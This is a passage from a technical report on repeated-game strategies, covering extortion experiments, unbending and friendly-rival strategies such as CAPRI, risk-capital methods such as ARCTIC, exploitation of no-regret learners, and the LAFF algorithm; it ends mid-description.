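*Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner’s dilemma* (Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski, 2014) reports a test of this on 60 biology students in Kiel and Hamburg. Each student played 60 rounds against one of four computer programs, without knowing how long the game would last or what kind of opponent they faced. Two programs were extortionate and two generous, and each type had a strong version (χ = 3) and a mild one (χ = 1.5). The payoffs were 50, 30, 10 and 0 cents, which match the game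 used here if one unit is ten cents.

Both extortioners earned more than the students they played but less than the two generous programs, which earned less than their own student opponents. Strong extortion averaged 1.92 points a round and mild extortion 2.08, while mild generosity averaged 2.35 and strong generosity 2.37, with each point worth ten cents. The strong extortioner would have averaged 3.73 if the students had always cooperated.

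The students cooperated in 34.2 percent of rounds with extortioners and 67.7 percent with generous programs, though in both cases cooperating fully would have earned them the most. With generous programs, cooperation rose from 53 percent in the first ten rounds to 76 percent in the last ten. With extortioners, the rise from 30 to 40 percent was not statistically significant, and a third of the students never cooperated in the last ten rounds. Against a strong extortioner, each 10-percentage-point drop in a student's cooperation rate lowered the student's payoff by about 0.11 points a round and the extortioner's by 0.29.

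Hilbe and colleagues interpret this as costly punishment, and more than half the participants said afterwards that wanting equality had affected their decisions. But ordinary reciprocity could produce much of the same pattern. Across the experiment, students cooperated 81 percent of the time after the program had cooperated and 22 percent of the time otherwise. Someone who reciprocates this way would withhold cooperation from an extortioner even without noticing the unfair split.

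The students may also have needed more time to learn. In *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2016) tested the two strong programs again with 256 students, varying the length of the game and whether the students knew they were playing a computer. Extortion scored higher than generosity in only one of the four settings, when students played 500 rounds and knew their opponent was a computer. It averaged 2.94 points there, against 2.26 for generosity, and its average rose to 3.13 in the last 60 rounds, above the score for mutual cooperation. When students knew but played only 60 rounds, the two programs scored about the same. When students didn't know, generosity scored higher, and its advantage was larger over 500 rounds than over 60.

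People learn to give in to extortion, but apparently not when the extortioner might be a person. Wang and colleagues suggest that people demand less fairness from a machine. People may also see less point in resisting a machine that won't change its strategy. The experiment can't distinguish between these two explanations.

How much human players earn from extortion depends on the game's incentives. In *Extortion strategies resist disciplining when higher competitiveness is rewarded with extra gain*, when there was no incentive to win, people who played like extortioners outscored their partners but earned less than generous players. Extortion was profitable only with a €10 bonus for competitiveness, and extortioners who could win the bonus didn't become more cooperative when their partners retaliated. *Asymmetric Power Boosts Extortion in an Economic Experiment* reports that players with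 more strategic power than their partners earned 27.1 cents if they were extortionate and 22.1 if they weren't, while the extortioners' partners got 16.1. D'Arcangelo, Andreozzi and Faillo (2021), in *Human players manage to extort more than the mutual cooperation payoff*, found that attempts at extortion succeeded only in games where extortion was part of an equilibrium, and destroyed cooperation in other games.

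### Strategies that make extortion backfire

Chen and Fu looked for fixed strategies against which an extortioner earns less the higher it sets χ, so that its best choice is a fair split. They call these strategies unbending. All generous zero-determinant strategies are unbending at the payoffs used here. An extortioner forces the two players' payoffs onto one line and a generous player forces them onto another, so the payoffs fall where the lines cross. Raising χ moves that point down the generous player's line. The next table compares this with full cooperation. Each cell gives the extortioner's average payoff first and the agent's second.

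| Extortion factor χ | Against a full cooperator | Against a generous player with factor 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3, 3 | 3, 3 |
| 2 | 3.5, 2.25 | 2.33, 1.67 |
| 3 | 3.73, 1.91 | 2.2, 1.4 |
| 5 | 3.94, 1.59 | 2.11, 1.22 |

A self-interested extortioner scores more against the full cooperator by raising χ, the extortion factor, but does best against the generous player by lowering χ to 1, where its strategy behaves like tit-for-tat.

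This protection lowers the agent's score whenever the extortioner doesn't adapt. At χ = 2, the agent gets 1.67, while a full cooperator would get 2.25. Press and Dyson held the extortioner fixed and let the other player learn, while Chen and Fu mostly held the other player fixed and let the extortioner learn. In both cases, the player that didn't learn imposed its terms. Chen and Fu also let both sides adapt, and report that unbending players can still enforce fairness as long as they remain partly unbending.

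Some unbending strategies led every learner that reacted only to the other side's last move to cooperate. With others, the outcome depended on where the learner started and could be permanent defection. In a simulated population of 100, extortioners almost vanished under strong selection. *Unbending strategies shepherd cooperation and suppress extortion in spatial populations* (2024) considers players on a grid who interact with their neighbours. Extortioners with a large χ can make up half of a population that otherwise contains only unconditional cooperators. Once unbending players join, extortioners can't dominate however large χ is.

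### Partners and rivals

Each strategy discussed so far is either a partner or a rival. A partner strategy cooperates fully with a copy of itself, and no opponent can average more than R against it. Generous tit-for-tat, with g above 0 and below 1/3, and the generous zero-determinant strategies are partners. Rivals, also called unbeatable strategies, include the extortionate strategies, always defect, tit-for-tat and grim trigger.

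Murase and Baek use the term "friendly rival" for a strategy that is both a partner and a rival. Without errors, tit-for-tat and grim trigger both qualify. With errors, the agent has to forgive accidental defections to be a partner and punish deliberate ones to be a rival, but it can't tell them apart. No value of g solves this for a strategy that depends only on the other side's last move.

Adding the agent's own last move to its memory isn't enough, at least for strategies without randomness. To be unbeatable, the agent must defect after cooperating with a defector and after mutual defection, or a permanent defector can keep exploiting it. To be a partner, it must cooperate after mutual cooperation. The only choice left is what to do after defecting against a cooperator. Cooperating then makes the strategy tit-for-tat, in which one mistake starts a cycle of retaliation, while defecting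 makes it grim trigger, in which one mistake ends cooperation.

Murase and Baek therefore searched longer memories with a supercomputer. Of the 65,536 strategies that remember two rounds and don't use randomness, 7,639 return to full cooperation with a copy after rare errors, 2,144 are unbeatable, and 8, called friendly rivals, meet both conditions. With three rounds, about 7 trillion of the roughly 1.8 × 10¹⁹ strategies are friendly rivals, or about 4 in every 10 million. To test whether a strategy is unbeatable, the program maps every possible history and every move an opponent could make from it. The opponent can't stay ahead if no repeating loop lets it exploit the agent more often than the agent exploits it.

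### The five rules of CAPRI

From this list, Murase and Baek picked a strategy that people can follow, and named it CAPRI after its five rules. Its choice each round depends on both players' moves in the last three rounds.

1. Cooperate if both sides cooperated in all three rounds.
2. Accept punishment. After defecting by mistake from mutual cooperation, cooperate while the other side defects once, and keep cooperating afterwards.
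3. Punish once. If the other side defects from mutual cooperation, defect in the next round, then cooperate again if it accepted the punishment.
4. Recover. If either side cooperates during mutual defection, take this as a chance to resume cooperation.
5. In all other cases, defect.

Suppose two CAPRI players have been cooperating and A defects by accident in round 4.

| Round | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
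|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A's move | C | D | C | C | C |
| B's move | C | C | D | C | C |
| A's points | 3 | 5 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| B's points | 3 | 0 | 5 | 3 | 3 |

In round 5, B punishes under the third rule and A cooperates under the second. Each player has lost 1 point compared with uninterrupted cooperation, and neither is ahead. No friendly rival can recover faster, because the victim must defect at least once to remain unbeatable. Contrite tit-for-tat makes the same moves, but it must track who is in good standing, whereas CAPRI needs only the last three rounds of moves.

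An opponent who defects permanently gets 5 points once and 1 point a round after that, so the agent falls only one point short of its security value in total. The opportunist who defects every other round does even worse. CAPRI punishes the first defection and then cooperates, but a second defection right after that fits none of its first four rules, so it defects in every round from then on. If the opportunist keeps alternating, CAPRI averages 3 points in the long run and the opportunist averages 0.5, compared with the 4 it averaged against tit-for-two-tats.

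Two CAPRI players stuck in mutual defection can escape if one of them cooperates by accident. Under the fourth rule, both cooperate in the next round and continue from there. Two grim trigger players would keep defecting.

Two rounds of memory aren't enough for these rules. Suppose the opponent defects, the agent punishes while the opponent cooperates, and the opponent then defects again while the agent cooperates. An agent that remembers only the last two rounds sees its own defection followed by the opponent's. That looks the same as a mistake of its own followed by a fair punishment, so it cooperates, and the opponent can exploit it repeatedly. The third round shows who started it. (Friendly rivals with a two-round memory do exist. They use more roundabout rules based on tit-for-tat, and the best known of them takes a round longer to recover.)

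A player using CAPRI can announce it, because an opponent who knows the rules still can't outscore them and does best by cooperating. The rules also stay the same when the payoffs change, whereas a zero-determinant strategy has probabilities that depend on the exact payoffs. Murase and Baek extend the result to some versions of Chicken, but being unbeatable is worth less there. An opponent who always dares makes CAPRI dare forever, which leaves both players with the worst payoff in the game, below CAPRI's security value.

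CAPRI has weaknesses in the prisoner's dilemma as well. Its recovery from mistakes depends on both players having the same record of what happened. If A misreads one of B's moves as a defection, A punishes, B sees an unprovoked defection and punishes in turn, and by the fourth round after the misreading both are defecting. They continue until one of them cooperates by accident. Cooperation can also break down when CAPRI plays against tit-for-tat. If the tit-for-tat player defects by mistake, it cooperates while CAPRI punishes it, but copies the punishment one round later. CAPRI treats this as a new offence, and both end up defecting. CAPRI's own slips do no lasting harm, and once both are defecting, only an accidental cooperation by CAPRI restores cooperation. If both players slip equally often, they therefore spend half of a long game cooperating and half defecting, averaging 2 points per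 round, compared with 2.25 for two plain tit-for-tat players.

Finally, CAPRI exploits unconditional cooperators. After an accidental defection it cooperates, but an unconditional cooperator doesn't punish it. None of CAPRI's other rules covers that history, so it starts defecting and earns 5 points a round. Murase and Baek regard this as an advantage in an evolving population, but a prosocial agent should avoid it. Friendly rivals don't have to behave this way, since about 2.8 trillion of the 7 trillion don't out-earn an unconditional cooperator.

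### When is it worth being unbeatable?

Being unbeatable has no value in itself for an agent that cares only about its own points. Tournaments that rank players by their average score show this. *Recognising and evaluating the effectiveness of extortion in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2019) analyses a tournament of 204 strategies. The best ones cooperated with strong opponents and exploited weak ones, which no memory-one strategy can do. Extortioners did badly against each other. *Properties of winning Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma strategies* (Glynatsi, Knight and Harper, 2024) compares 195 strategies in thousands of tournaments and finds none that did well in every setting.

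In evolution, players spread by earning more than others, so falling behind can matter. Murase and Baek proved that no newcomer has a better than neutral chance of taking over a population of friendly rivals, whatever the population's size. In their first simulations, CAPRI was the most common single strategy under almost all the conditions they tried. But its competitors could react only to the other side's last move, and the researchers had put CAPRI into the simulation, whereas in evolution one of these very rare strategies would first have to arise.

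In *Grouping promotes both partnership and rivalry with long memory in direct reciprocity*, Murase and Baek (2023) ran a harder test, drawing new strategies at random from those with up to three rounds of memory. When everyone played with everyone else, only about one player in a thousand was a friendly rival, meaning a strategy that cooperates fully with itself and is never beaten. Strategies that only cooperated with themselves did well enough in large populations where cooperation was very valuable, while those that only avoided being beaten did well enough in small populations or where cooperation brought little benefit.

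Friendly rivals took over when Murase and Baek divided the population into a thousand pairs. Players played only against their partner but sometimes copied successful players from other pairs. A strategy therefore had to earn at least as much as its partner to spread within a pair, and earn a lot with copies of itself to spread between pairs. Win-stay lose-shift met the second requirement but kept losing to always defect within pairs, so when strategies could remember only one round, the two coexisted and cooperation stayed at a middling level. With three rounds of memory, friendly rivals met both requirements and cooperation came close to 100 percent, even when its benefit was only 1.5 times its cost.

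Friendly rivals prevailed only when new random strategies made up more than about one in a thousand of the events that could change a group's strategy. When new strategies were rarer, less guarded cooperators gradually replaced the friendly rivals. The two types cooperate with each other and earn the same, so the less guarded type can spread by chance. When new strategies appear more often, so do defectors, which drive out the less guarded cooperators before they can take over.

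## How much safety must an agent give up to start cooperating?

CAPRI, tit-for-tat and grim trigger all open by cooperating, so each loses one point to a permanent defector. An agent that cooperates in round one with probability α loses α(P − S) = α points on average to the same defector, so an agent that must lose nothing needs α = 0. If two copies of tit-for-tat open by defecting, as this requires, they never start cooperating.

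If the players meet only once, an agent has no way to ease this trade-off. *Safe Exploitative Play with Untrusted Type Beliefs* (2024) calculates it for matching pennies, a zero-sum game in which one player wins if two coins match and the other wins if they don't. A player who acts on a prediction about the opponent can miss out on winnings if the prediction is right, or lose if it is wrong. Any strategy that misses at most 1 − λ in the good case must risk at least 1 + λ in the bad one, so lowering the limit on missed winnings raises the minimum risk by the same amount. The trade-off is less severe in a repeated game, because an agent can cover later risks with earlier gains.

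### Risking only what has been won

*Safe Opponent Exploitation* (Ganzfried and Sandholm, 2015) shows how an agent can exploit an opponent's mistakes in zero-sum games such as poker without endangering its own guaranteed payoff. According to Jeary and Turrini, Ganzfried and Sandholm had earlier conjectured that this was impossible, then disproved their own conjecture.

One of their rules is called "Risk What You've Won in Expectation". The agent keeps an account, k, that starts at zero. In each round it picks the strategy that does best against its model of the opponent, but only from strategies whose worst case is at most k below the security value. It then updates the account:

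new k = old k + expected payoff of its strategy against what the opponent did − security value.

An opponent's mistake increases k, and a risk that goes badly reduces k by at most its current value. Since k never becomes negative, the agent's expected total never falls below its guarantee.

The words "in expectation" are essential. Suppose a rock-paper-scissors player picks at random and happens to win the first round. Its expected payoff was still 0, so it has nothing it can safely risk. If it always played rock after a first-round win, an opponent who knew this could answer with paper. The second round would then cancel any first-round win, but first-round losses would still count, so the player's expected total over the two rounds would be −1/3.

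Jeary and Turrini tested a close variant in a simplified poker game with six cards. One opponent invited exploitation by playing randomly for 100 hands, then switched to a best response for the remaining 900. The agent lost 0.035 per hand, slightly less than the 0.041 that a fixed near-equilibrium strategy lost. A small loss is normal because the first player is at a disadvantage in this game. Against an opponent who played randomly throughout, the agent won 0.27 per hand and the fixed strategy won 0.14.

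An older method, from *Safe Strategies for Agent Modelling in Games* (McCracken and Bowling, 2004), gives the agent something to risk even if the opponent makes no mistakes. It keeps a similar account but adds a small allowance every round, set at β/t in round t, where β is the gap between the security value and the worst possible payoff. At the payoffs used here β is 1, so the allowances add up to 2.9 points in ten rounds and 7.5 in a thousand. The total grows without limit, but the loss per round shrinks to zero.

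They tested the safeguard on 24 programs from a rock-paper-scissors competition. Fifteen scored significantly higher with it, and none scored significantly lower. The programs made their own predictions, some of them poor, and the safeguard only limited how much they could risk on each one. *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits* (2026) also separates prediction from safety. It computes each strategy's worst case exactly in the original game, so a wrong model of the opponent can't make a risky strategy look safe.

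Damer and Gini's *Safely Using Predictions in General-Sum Normal Form Games* extends the idea of a chosen safety margin to games where both sides can gain. In the prisoner's dilemma, however, an agent that starts with an empty account can add to it only by defecting while the other side cooperates. A tit-for-tat player cooperates in round one, which gives the agent 4 points. But a second agent with an empty account never cooperates, so neither can add to its account.

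### A little risk capital

Roman and colleagues suggest giving the agent a small amount of risk capital, ε, to start cooperating. They describe its caution as a belief about the opponent. The agent assigns probability 1 − ε to facing an adversary that does as much damage as possible, and probability ε to facing a reciprocator that will cooperate more in future if the agent cooperates now.

This belief limits what the agent will risk. Suppose a plan loses L against the adversary and gains G with the reciprocator, both measured from the security value. The agent accepts the plan only if εG is at least (1 − ε)L, which rearranges to

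L ≤ ε(G + L).

G + L can't exceed the difference between the best and worst possible payoffs, so the agent's expected loss is at most ε times that difference. If payoffs are scaled to run from 0 to 1, the agent's strategy is therefore ε-safe. *Safe Equilibrium* (2022) proposes a related mixture for games that aren't zero-sum, but in that mixture the opponent follows the agent's model with probability ε and otherwise plays a best response.

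Cooperation can return more than it risks, so even a tiny starting capital can grow. The next table shows an agent that starts with 0.01 points and cooperates in each round with a probability equal to its capital, up to 1. Its partner defects in round one and in each later round cooperates with the probability the agent used in the round before.

| Round | Capital | Agent's chance of cooperating | Partner's chance of cooperating | Expected change in capital |
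|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0 | −0.01 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.01 | +0.04 |
| 3 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0 | −0.04 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0.04 | +0.16 |
| 5 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0 | −0.16 |
| 6 | 0 | 0 | 0.16 | +0.64 |
| 7 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0 | −0.64 |
| 8 | 0 | 0 | 0.64 | +2.56 |
| 9 | 2.56 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| 10 | 1.56 | 1 | 1 | +2 |

From round 10, both players cooperate every time. The capital quadruples every two rounds, so starting with a hundredth as much, 0.0001, only delays the first round in which the agent is certain to cooperate from round 9 to round 15. Against a permanent defector, the agent loses its 0.01 in round one and nothing after that, whereas an agent with a fixed level of generosity keeps losing for as long as the game lasts.

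### Proposition 5

The general version is Roman and colleagues' Proposition 5. Let αₖ be the highest probability with which the agent can cooperate in round k without exceeding its allowance, counting rounds from zero. Let d be the most that the partner returns per unit of the agent's cooperation in the previous round. Then

αₖ = αₖ₋₁ + Cαₖ₋₂, where C = d/(P − S).

C is the return on each point risked. When C is 1, each term is the sum of the two before it, as in the Fibonacci numbers. The sequence then soon grows by a factor of about 1.618 per round. In general, the growth factor is Φ = (1 + √(1 + 4C))/2.

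The chance of cooperating in round t is then at most about εΦᵗ. This bound reaches 1 when t = log(1/ε)/log Φ, so the wait grows only with the logarithm of 1/ε. At ε = 0.01 and Φ = 1.618, the wait is 4.61/0.48 = 9.6, or about ten rounds. Halving ε adds less than one and a half rounds.

In a game of n rounds, with I for the wait in whole rounds, Proposition 5 puts the cost of caution at

V* − V ≥ (I/n)V* − dε(Φ^(I+1) − 1)/(Φ − 1),

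where V* is the best total any strategy could get with the reciprocator and V is what the ε-safe agent gets. The first term on the right is the value of the rounds spent waiting, and the second is a credit for what the agent earns in the meantime. Once the game is longer than the wait, a longer game doesn't raise the cost.

A lower bound alone can't show that an agent loses little by being cautious. Roman and colleagues also need their claim that some ε-safe strategy reaches the bound. They prove this for the case where the agent's surplus in each round is exactly d times its cooperation in the round before. This leaves out what the agent loses by cooperating. The table above includes that loss, and the capital still doubles every round on average, so the result is still logarithmic.

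The proof also has a small error at the start. By its own bound, the first probability of cooperating is ε/(P − S), but the induction begins from ε. The corrected wait is log((P − S)/ε)/log Φ. This changes nothing at the payoffs used here, because P − S is 1. In the paper's prisoner's dilemma, P − S is 0.25, so the agent could begin by cooperating four times as often as the proof assumes. With a growth factor of 1.618, the stated bound therefore overstates the wait by about three rounds.

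A more serious difficulty is that the argument assumes, as Roman and colleagues state, a partner who can see the agent's intended mix of moves and respond to those probabilities. Most real partners see only the moves. Against a permanent defector, an agent with ε = 0.01 can make an average of only 0.01 cooperative moves in the whole game. A partner who waits for the agent to go first looks exactly like a permanent defector until the agent cooperates, so the agent will start cooperation with such a partner in at most one game in a hundred. To be certain of starting, it needs an ε of P − S, or one point, which is the same amount that tit-for-tat risks.

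### The ARCTIC algorithm

Roman and colleagues turned the idea into an algorithm called ARCTIC (Accumulating Risk Capital Through Investing in Cooperation). It needs the security value in advance, and it normally starts with ε = 0. The designer also chooses a threshold x. The imagined reciprocator will cooperate fully in later rounds if the agent cooperates with probability x or more, and will stop cooperating otherwise. Each round has four steps:

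1. The agent mixes its two beliefs, giving the reciprocator a weight of ε and the adversary 1 − ε.
2. It works out which strategy has the highest expected payoff under that mixture.
3. It plays that strategy and observes the opponent's move.
4. It adds to ε its expected payoff against that move minus the security value, divided by the largest payoff difference in the game (5 here), and caps the result at 1.

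Suppose x is 1 and the opponent plays tit-for-tat.

| Round | ε at the start | ARCTIC | Tit-for-tat | Surplus in points | ε afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | Defects | Cooperates | +4 | 0.8 |
| 2 | 0.8 | Cooperates | Defects | −1 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 0.6 | Cooperates | Cooperates | +2 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | Cooperates | Cooperates | +2 | 1 |

ARCTIC begins by taking the temptation payoff, uses part of it to absorb the retaliation, and cooperates from then on. But when two copies start with zero capital, each defects, earns exactly the security value and stays at zero. In the paper's simulations of 100 rounds, ARCTIC gradually built up cooperation with itself, but 5 percent of moves were random, and an accidental cooperation gave the other copy its first capital.

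The algorithm can also risk more capital than it has. In a long game with the paper's discount factor of 0.9, its condition for cooperating requires an ε of only about 0.04, which corresponds to 0.2 points, but cooperating risks a whole point. Taken literally, this condition lets ARCTIC end up as much as 0.8 points below its guarantee, although it will then defect until it has made up the difference.

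An opponent who wants points can take far more than that. Suppose ARCTIC has reached ε = 1 and the opponent repeats a cycle of two defections and one cooperation. The capital falls to 0.8, then 0.6, then returns to 1, so the agent keeps cooperating. It averages 1 point per round, its security value, while the opponent averages 4.33. An extortioner approaches the same split as its demands grow without limit. Roman and colleagues say their method protects against adversaries, but they concede that an exploiter can hold the agent below its fair share as long as it leaves the agent slightly more than the security value.

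### What the trained agents did

Roman and colleagues also trained neural networks by reinforcement learning to follow these beliefs. Their prisoner's dilemma has payoffs of 1, 0.75, 0.25 and 0, which is this report's game with T reduced to 4 and every payoff divided by four. In their stag hunt, each player gets 1 if both hunt stag and 0.25 if both hunt hare. If only one hunts stag, that player gets 0 and the other gets 0.75. The table gives ARCTIC's average total over 100 rounds, with initial capital of 0 and of 1.

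| ARCTIC's partner | Prisoner's dilemma, ε = 0 | Prisoner's dilemma, ε = 1 | Stag hunt, ε = 0 | Stag hunt, ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A copy of itself | 34.12 | 45.35 | 27.02 | 73.36 |
| An optimist | 57.84 | 56.23 | 93.52 | 94.56 |
| An ordinary learner | 24.83 | 24.65 | 94.31 | 95.19 |
| An adversary | 24.82 | 24.64 | 24.85 | 24.60 |
| *Full mutual cooperation* | 75 | 75 | 100 | 100 |
| *Security value* | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 |

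The results largely support the security half of the theory. Against the adversary, ARCTIC lost at most 0.40 of its guaranteed 25, while the optimist, an agent trained to believe that every partner reciprocates, kept only 9.89 in the prisoner's dilemma and 0.34 in the stag hunt. But the trained network met its guarantee only approximately. With no initial capital, ARCTIC lost 0.18 in the prisoner's dilemma, where a perfectly safe agent would have lost nothing.

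The cooperation results were much worse. At these payoffs, the self-play score of 34.12 means that the two copies cooperated in only 18 percent of moves. With initial capital, the rate was 41 percent. In theory, agents with that much capital should have cooperated almost from the start.

Part of the shortfall is built into the setup. Roman and colleagues trained these agents with x = 0.5, so under ARCTIC's beliefs it gains nothing by cooperating more than half the time. Two players who both cooperate half the time score 50, so 45.35 is close to that ceiling. The scores with the optimist fit this explanation, since they imply that ARCTIC without initial capital cooperated with it in 49 percent of rounds. The 34.12 is still well short of 50, which shows how slowly two wary agents build trust when neither has initial capital.

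Initial capital raises cooperation in the stag hunt from almost none to a lot. Two ordinary learners did even better, scoring 99.53 each, but an ordinary learner scored only 0.13 against the adversary.

In both games, starting with capital raised the self-play score far more than it lowered the score against the adversary. In the prisoner's dilemma, it added 11.23 in self-play and lost another 0.18 against the adversary. In the stag hunt, it added 46.34 and lost 0.25. If an agent met only copies of itself and adversaries, the capital would raise its average score unless more than about 98 percent of its partners were adversaries. These figures average 300 games over three training runs, in games with two actions and a known security value. Roman and colleagues acknowledge that in larger environments an agent may know neither its security value nor which actions count as cooperation. There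 may also be several ways to cooperate, with different payoffs, and the agent would have to distinguish a partner's honest preference for one of them from an attempt to exploit it.

### Raising the stakes gradually

An agent that can cooperate in small steps doesn't need a partner who can read its intentions. It can lend a small sum, share one file or grant access for a day. The partner recognizes this as a small cooperative step and can return one of the same size.

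Biologists and economists had studied such relationships long before ARCTIC. Gilbert Roberts and Thomas Sherratt (1998), in *Development of cooperative relationships through increasing investment*, proposed a strategy called "raise-the-stakes", in which an agent first invests a little in its partner and then invests more when the partner matches it. The economist Joel Watson (1999), in *Starting Small and Renegotiation*, modelled two partners who don't know whether the other would rather cooperate or betray. They start with low stakes, so that a betrayal does little harm, and raise them as each becomes more confident in the other.

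Risk capital suits partial cooperation better than all-or-nothing moves. Suppose an agent in the prisoner's dilemma can cooperate at any scale from 0 to 1, with gains and losses in proportion. It starts with 0.01 points and always stakes all its capital, up to the full scale of 1. If the partner matches the stake, the agent gains twice what it risked, so its capital triples each round: 0.01, 0.03, 0.09, 0.27, 0.81. In round six the agent cooperates at full scale. If the partner betrays it before then, the agent loses only its winnings and the original 0.01.

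A patient exploiter, though, will match the agent while the stakes are tripling, because it gains more by betraying the agent later, when the prize is bigger. Starting with small stakes exposes impatient opponents and those who can't help defecting. Once the stakes reach their full size, only the threat of losing future cooperation deters patient exploiters.

Starting small also gives up more than it seems to. With a trustworthy partner, the agent gains 2.4 points over the security value in the first five rounds, while tit-for-tat would have gained 10. With a defector, it loses 0.99 fewer points than tit-for-tat. At these payoffs, tit-for-tat does better on average if more than about 12 percent of strangers are trustworthy.

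Caution makes more sense when an agent would lose a lot from a betrayal at full scale, but then its capital grows slowly. If the agent would lose 100 points from a betrayal and still gain 2 from cooperation, its capital would grow by only 2 percent per round. Starting with 1 point, it would need about 233 rounds to reach full cooperation.

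## Can an opponent exploit the way an agent learns?

An agent that raises its stakes step by step still follows a rule its designer chose in advance. Many agents instead learn how to play from the results of earlier rounds. Learning helps them adapt to strangers, but the opponent's moves partly determine those results. An opponent who understands the learning method can therefore steer what the agent learns.

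### Followers and bullies

A follower learns the best response to whatever the other player does. The simplest kind, fictitious play, counts how often the other player has chosen each action and plays the best reply to those frequencies. In the prisoner's dilemma, it always defects, because defecting scores higher whatever the frequencies are. This protects it from exploitation in that game but also rules out mutual cooperation.

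A more capable follower accounts for how its own moves affect what the other player does next. Q-learning, a standard reinforcement-learning method, can do this if it keeps track of recent rounds. It estimates the long-run payoff of each action in each situation, so it can learn that cooperating with tit-for-tat has a higher payoff than defecting.

The same ability makes a follower vulnerable to bullies. Against Extort-2, it learns to cooperate every time. In Chicken, it learns to yield to a player who always dares. The follower can't do better against an opponent that has fixed its strategy, but an opponent who expects such a reply has a good reason to fix its strategy that way.

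### Learning without regret

A large family of learning algorithms comes with a guarantee about regret, which is defined as

regret = what the best single action would have earned against the opponent's actual moves − what the agent earned.

A no-regret algorithm keeps this total small enough that the average per round shrinks to zero, whatever the opponent does. But the definition treats the opponent's moves as fixed. Each time the agent cooperates in the prisoner's dilemma, its regret grows by 2 points if the opponent cooperated and by 1 if the opponent defected. A no-regret learner must therefore almost stop cooperating, even with a tit-for-tat partner who would have rewarded cooperation.

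In Chicken, the same guarantee makes the agent yield to a player who always dares. *Strategizing against No-regret Learners* (2019) shows that this problem is general by proving that, under mild assumptions about the game, an opponent can get at least its Stackelberg value from any no-regret learner. That value is the most a player can earn by publicly committing to a fixed strategy, possibly a random one, when the other player responds with the best reply. In Chicken, the opponent's Stackelberg value is 1, which leaves the learner with 0.25.

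Some opponents can get even more by changing their strategy over time. This works in some games against "mean-based" learners, which favour the actions with the best record so far. These learners include popular algorithms such as multiplicative weights. The next table gives a small game built to show how this works, with the learner's payoff listed first.

| | Learner plays X | Learner plays Y | Learner plays Z |
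|---|---|---|---|
| Opponent plays A | 1, 0 | −4, −2 | 0, −2 |
| Opponent plays B | −4, 0 | 4, −2 | 0, 2 |

The opponent wants the learner to play Z while the opponent plays B. No fixed strategy earns the opponent more than 0 on average, because the learner prefers Y once the opponent plays B more than half the time. But suppose the opponent plays A for 100 rounds and then B for 100, and the learner always picks the action with the highest total so far.

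1. In the first 100 rounds, the learner plays X and earns 100 points.
2. In the next 25 rounds, X still has the best record, so the learner keeps playing it and loses all 100 points.
3. In the last 75 rounds, the learner plays Z, because Y's total is still negative from the first half. The opponent earns 2 points a round.

The opponent finishes with 150 points, or 0.75 per round. The learner finishes with 0, the same as it would have earned by playing the best single action throughout, so it has no regret. But playing Y instead of Z in the last 75 rounds would have earned it 300 points.

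Swap regret detects this mistake. For each action, it measures how much more the agent would have earned by playing some other action in all the rounds where it chose that one. According to Mansour, Mohri and colleagues (2022), in *Strategizing against Learners in Bayesian Games*, earlier work had shown that an algorithm whose average swap regret shrinks to zero keeps any opponent from averaging more than its Stackelberg value in the long run. They proved the converse, that if an algorithm can have a total swap regret of R, an opponent in some game can earn R/2 more than its Stackelberg value over all the rounds. They construct that game for the particular algorithm, so the result doesn't show that every game allows such exploitation. *Strategizing against No-Regret Learners in First-Price Auctions* (2024) finds that standard first-price auctions, for example, don't allow it against mean-based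 learners. When the agent has only two actions, low regret implies low swap regret, so low-regret learners can't be exploited this way in the prisoner's dilemma or Chicken either.

In *Is Learning in Games Good for the Learners?*, Brown, Schneider and Vodrahalli (2023) calculate the most that an opponent can extract from any no-regret learner. They consider every long-run mixture of the two players' moves that leaves the learner without regret, and find the one that gives the opponent the highest score. In the game above, this maximum is about 1.11 points per round, compared with the 0.75 that the opponent got by switching once. They prove that some no-regret algorithm gives up the maximum, but that in some games the common mean-based algorithms give up less.

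An opponent who doesn't know the agent's payoffs has to find its best commitment by trial and error. Brown and colleagues describe games where the search takes a reasonable number of rounds against any learner without swap regret, but exponentially many against a mean-based learner. So a learner without swap regret limits how much the opponent can win, but it can also be easier for the opponent to learn how to exploit.

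The protection has other limits. *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026) warns that the opponent's payoff may approach the Stackelberg value very slowly. The guarantee also weakens if the learner has private information that changes from round to round, such as what an item is worth to it. Mansour and colleagues show that running a separate low-swap-regret algorithm for each possible value isn't enough. They give a stronger condition that is sufficient, but their method for meeting it takes time that grows with the number of possible plans. With three actions and ten possible values, there are 3¹⁰ = 59,049 plans.

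Limiting an opponent to its Stackelberg value doesn't prevent bullying. The bully in Chicken gets exactly that value, so an algorithm can be as robust as this theory requires and still yield in every round.

### How LAFF decides when to stop following

In *Balancing Adaptability and Non-exploitability in Repeated Games*, DiGiovanni and Tewari designed an algorithm that learns from its opponent without rewarding bullies. Its name, LAFF, stands for Lead and Follow Fairly. DiGiovanni and Tewari consider three classes of opponent:

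- A bounded-memory opponent follows a fixed strategy based on the last few rounds. Tit-for-tat and most bullies are roughly of this type.
- A follower learns the best response once the agent's behaviour settles down. An unconditional follower accepts any split that the agent can enforce, while a conditional one insists on its fair value.
- An adversary may do anything.

LAFF has four sub-algorithms, called experts. The Conditional Follower uses Q-learning. The Egalitarian Leader plays its part of the fair solution and punishes deviations. The Bully Leader does the same with the most selfish split it can enforce. The Conditional Maximin expert plays the strategy with the highest worst-case payoff.

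LAFF can enforce a split, in the sense explained earlier, if

K × u ≥ K × s + r + ε,

where u is the opponent's average payoff under the split, s is its security value, r is the most it can gain from one deviation, K is the number of rounds of punishment and ε is a small positive margin. In the prisoner's dilemma with K = 2, s is 1 and r is 2, so the opponent must get slightly more than 2 points a round. The Bully Leader can therefore enforce a deal in which the opponent always cooperates and LAFF defects in just under a third of the rounds. LAFF then averages almost 3.67 points and its opponent just over 2.

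LAFF tries its experts in order of the payoff each could bring with the right opponent. After every block of rounds, it compares the current expert's average with a target and moves on if

average < target − slack.

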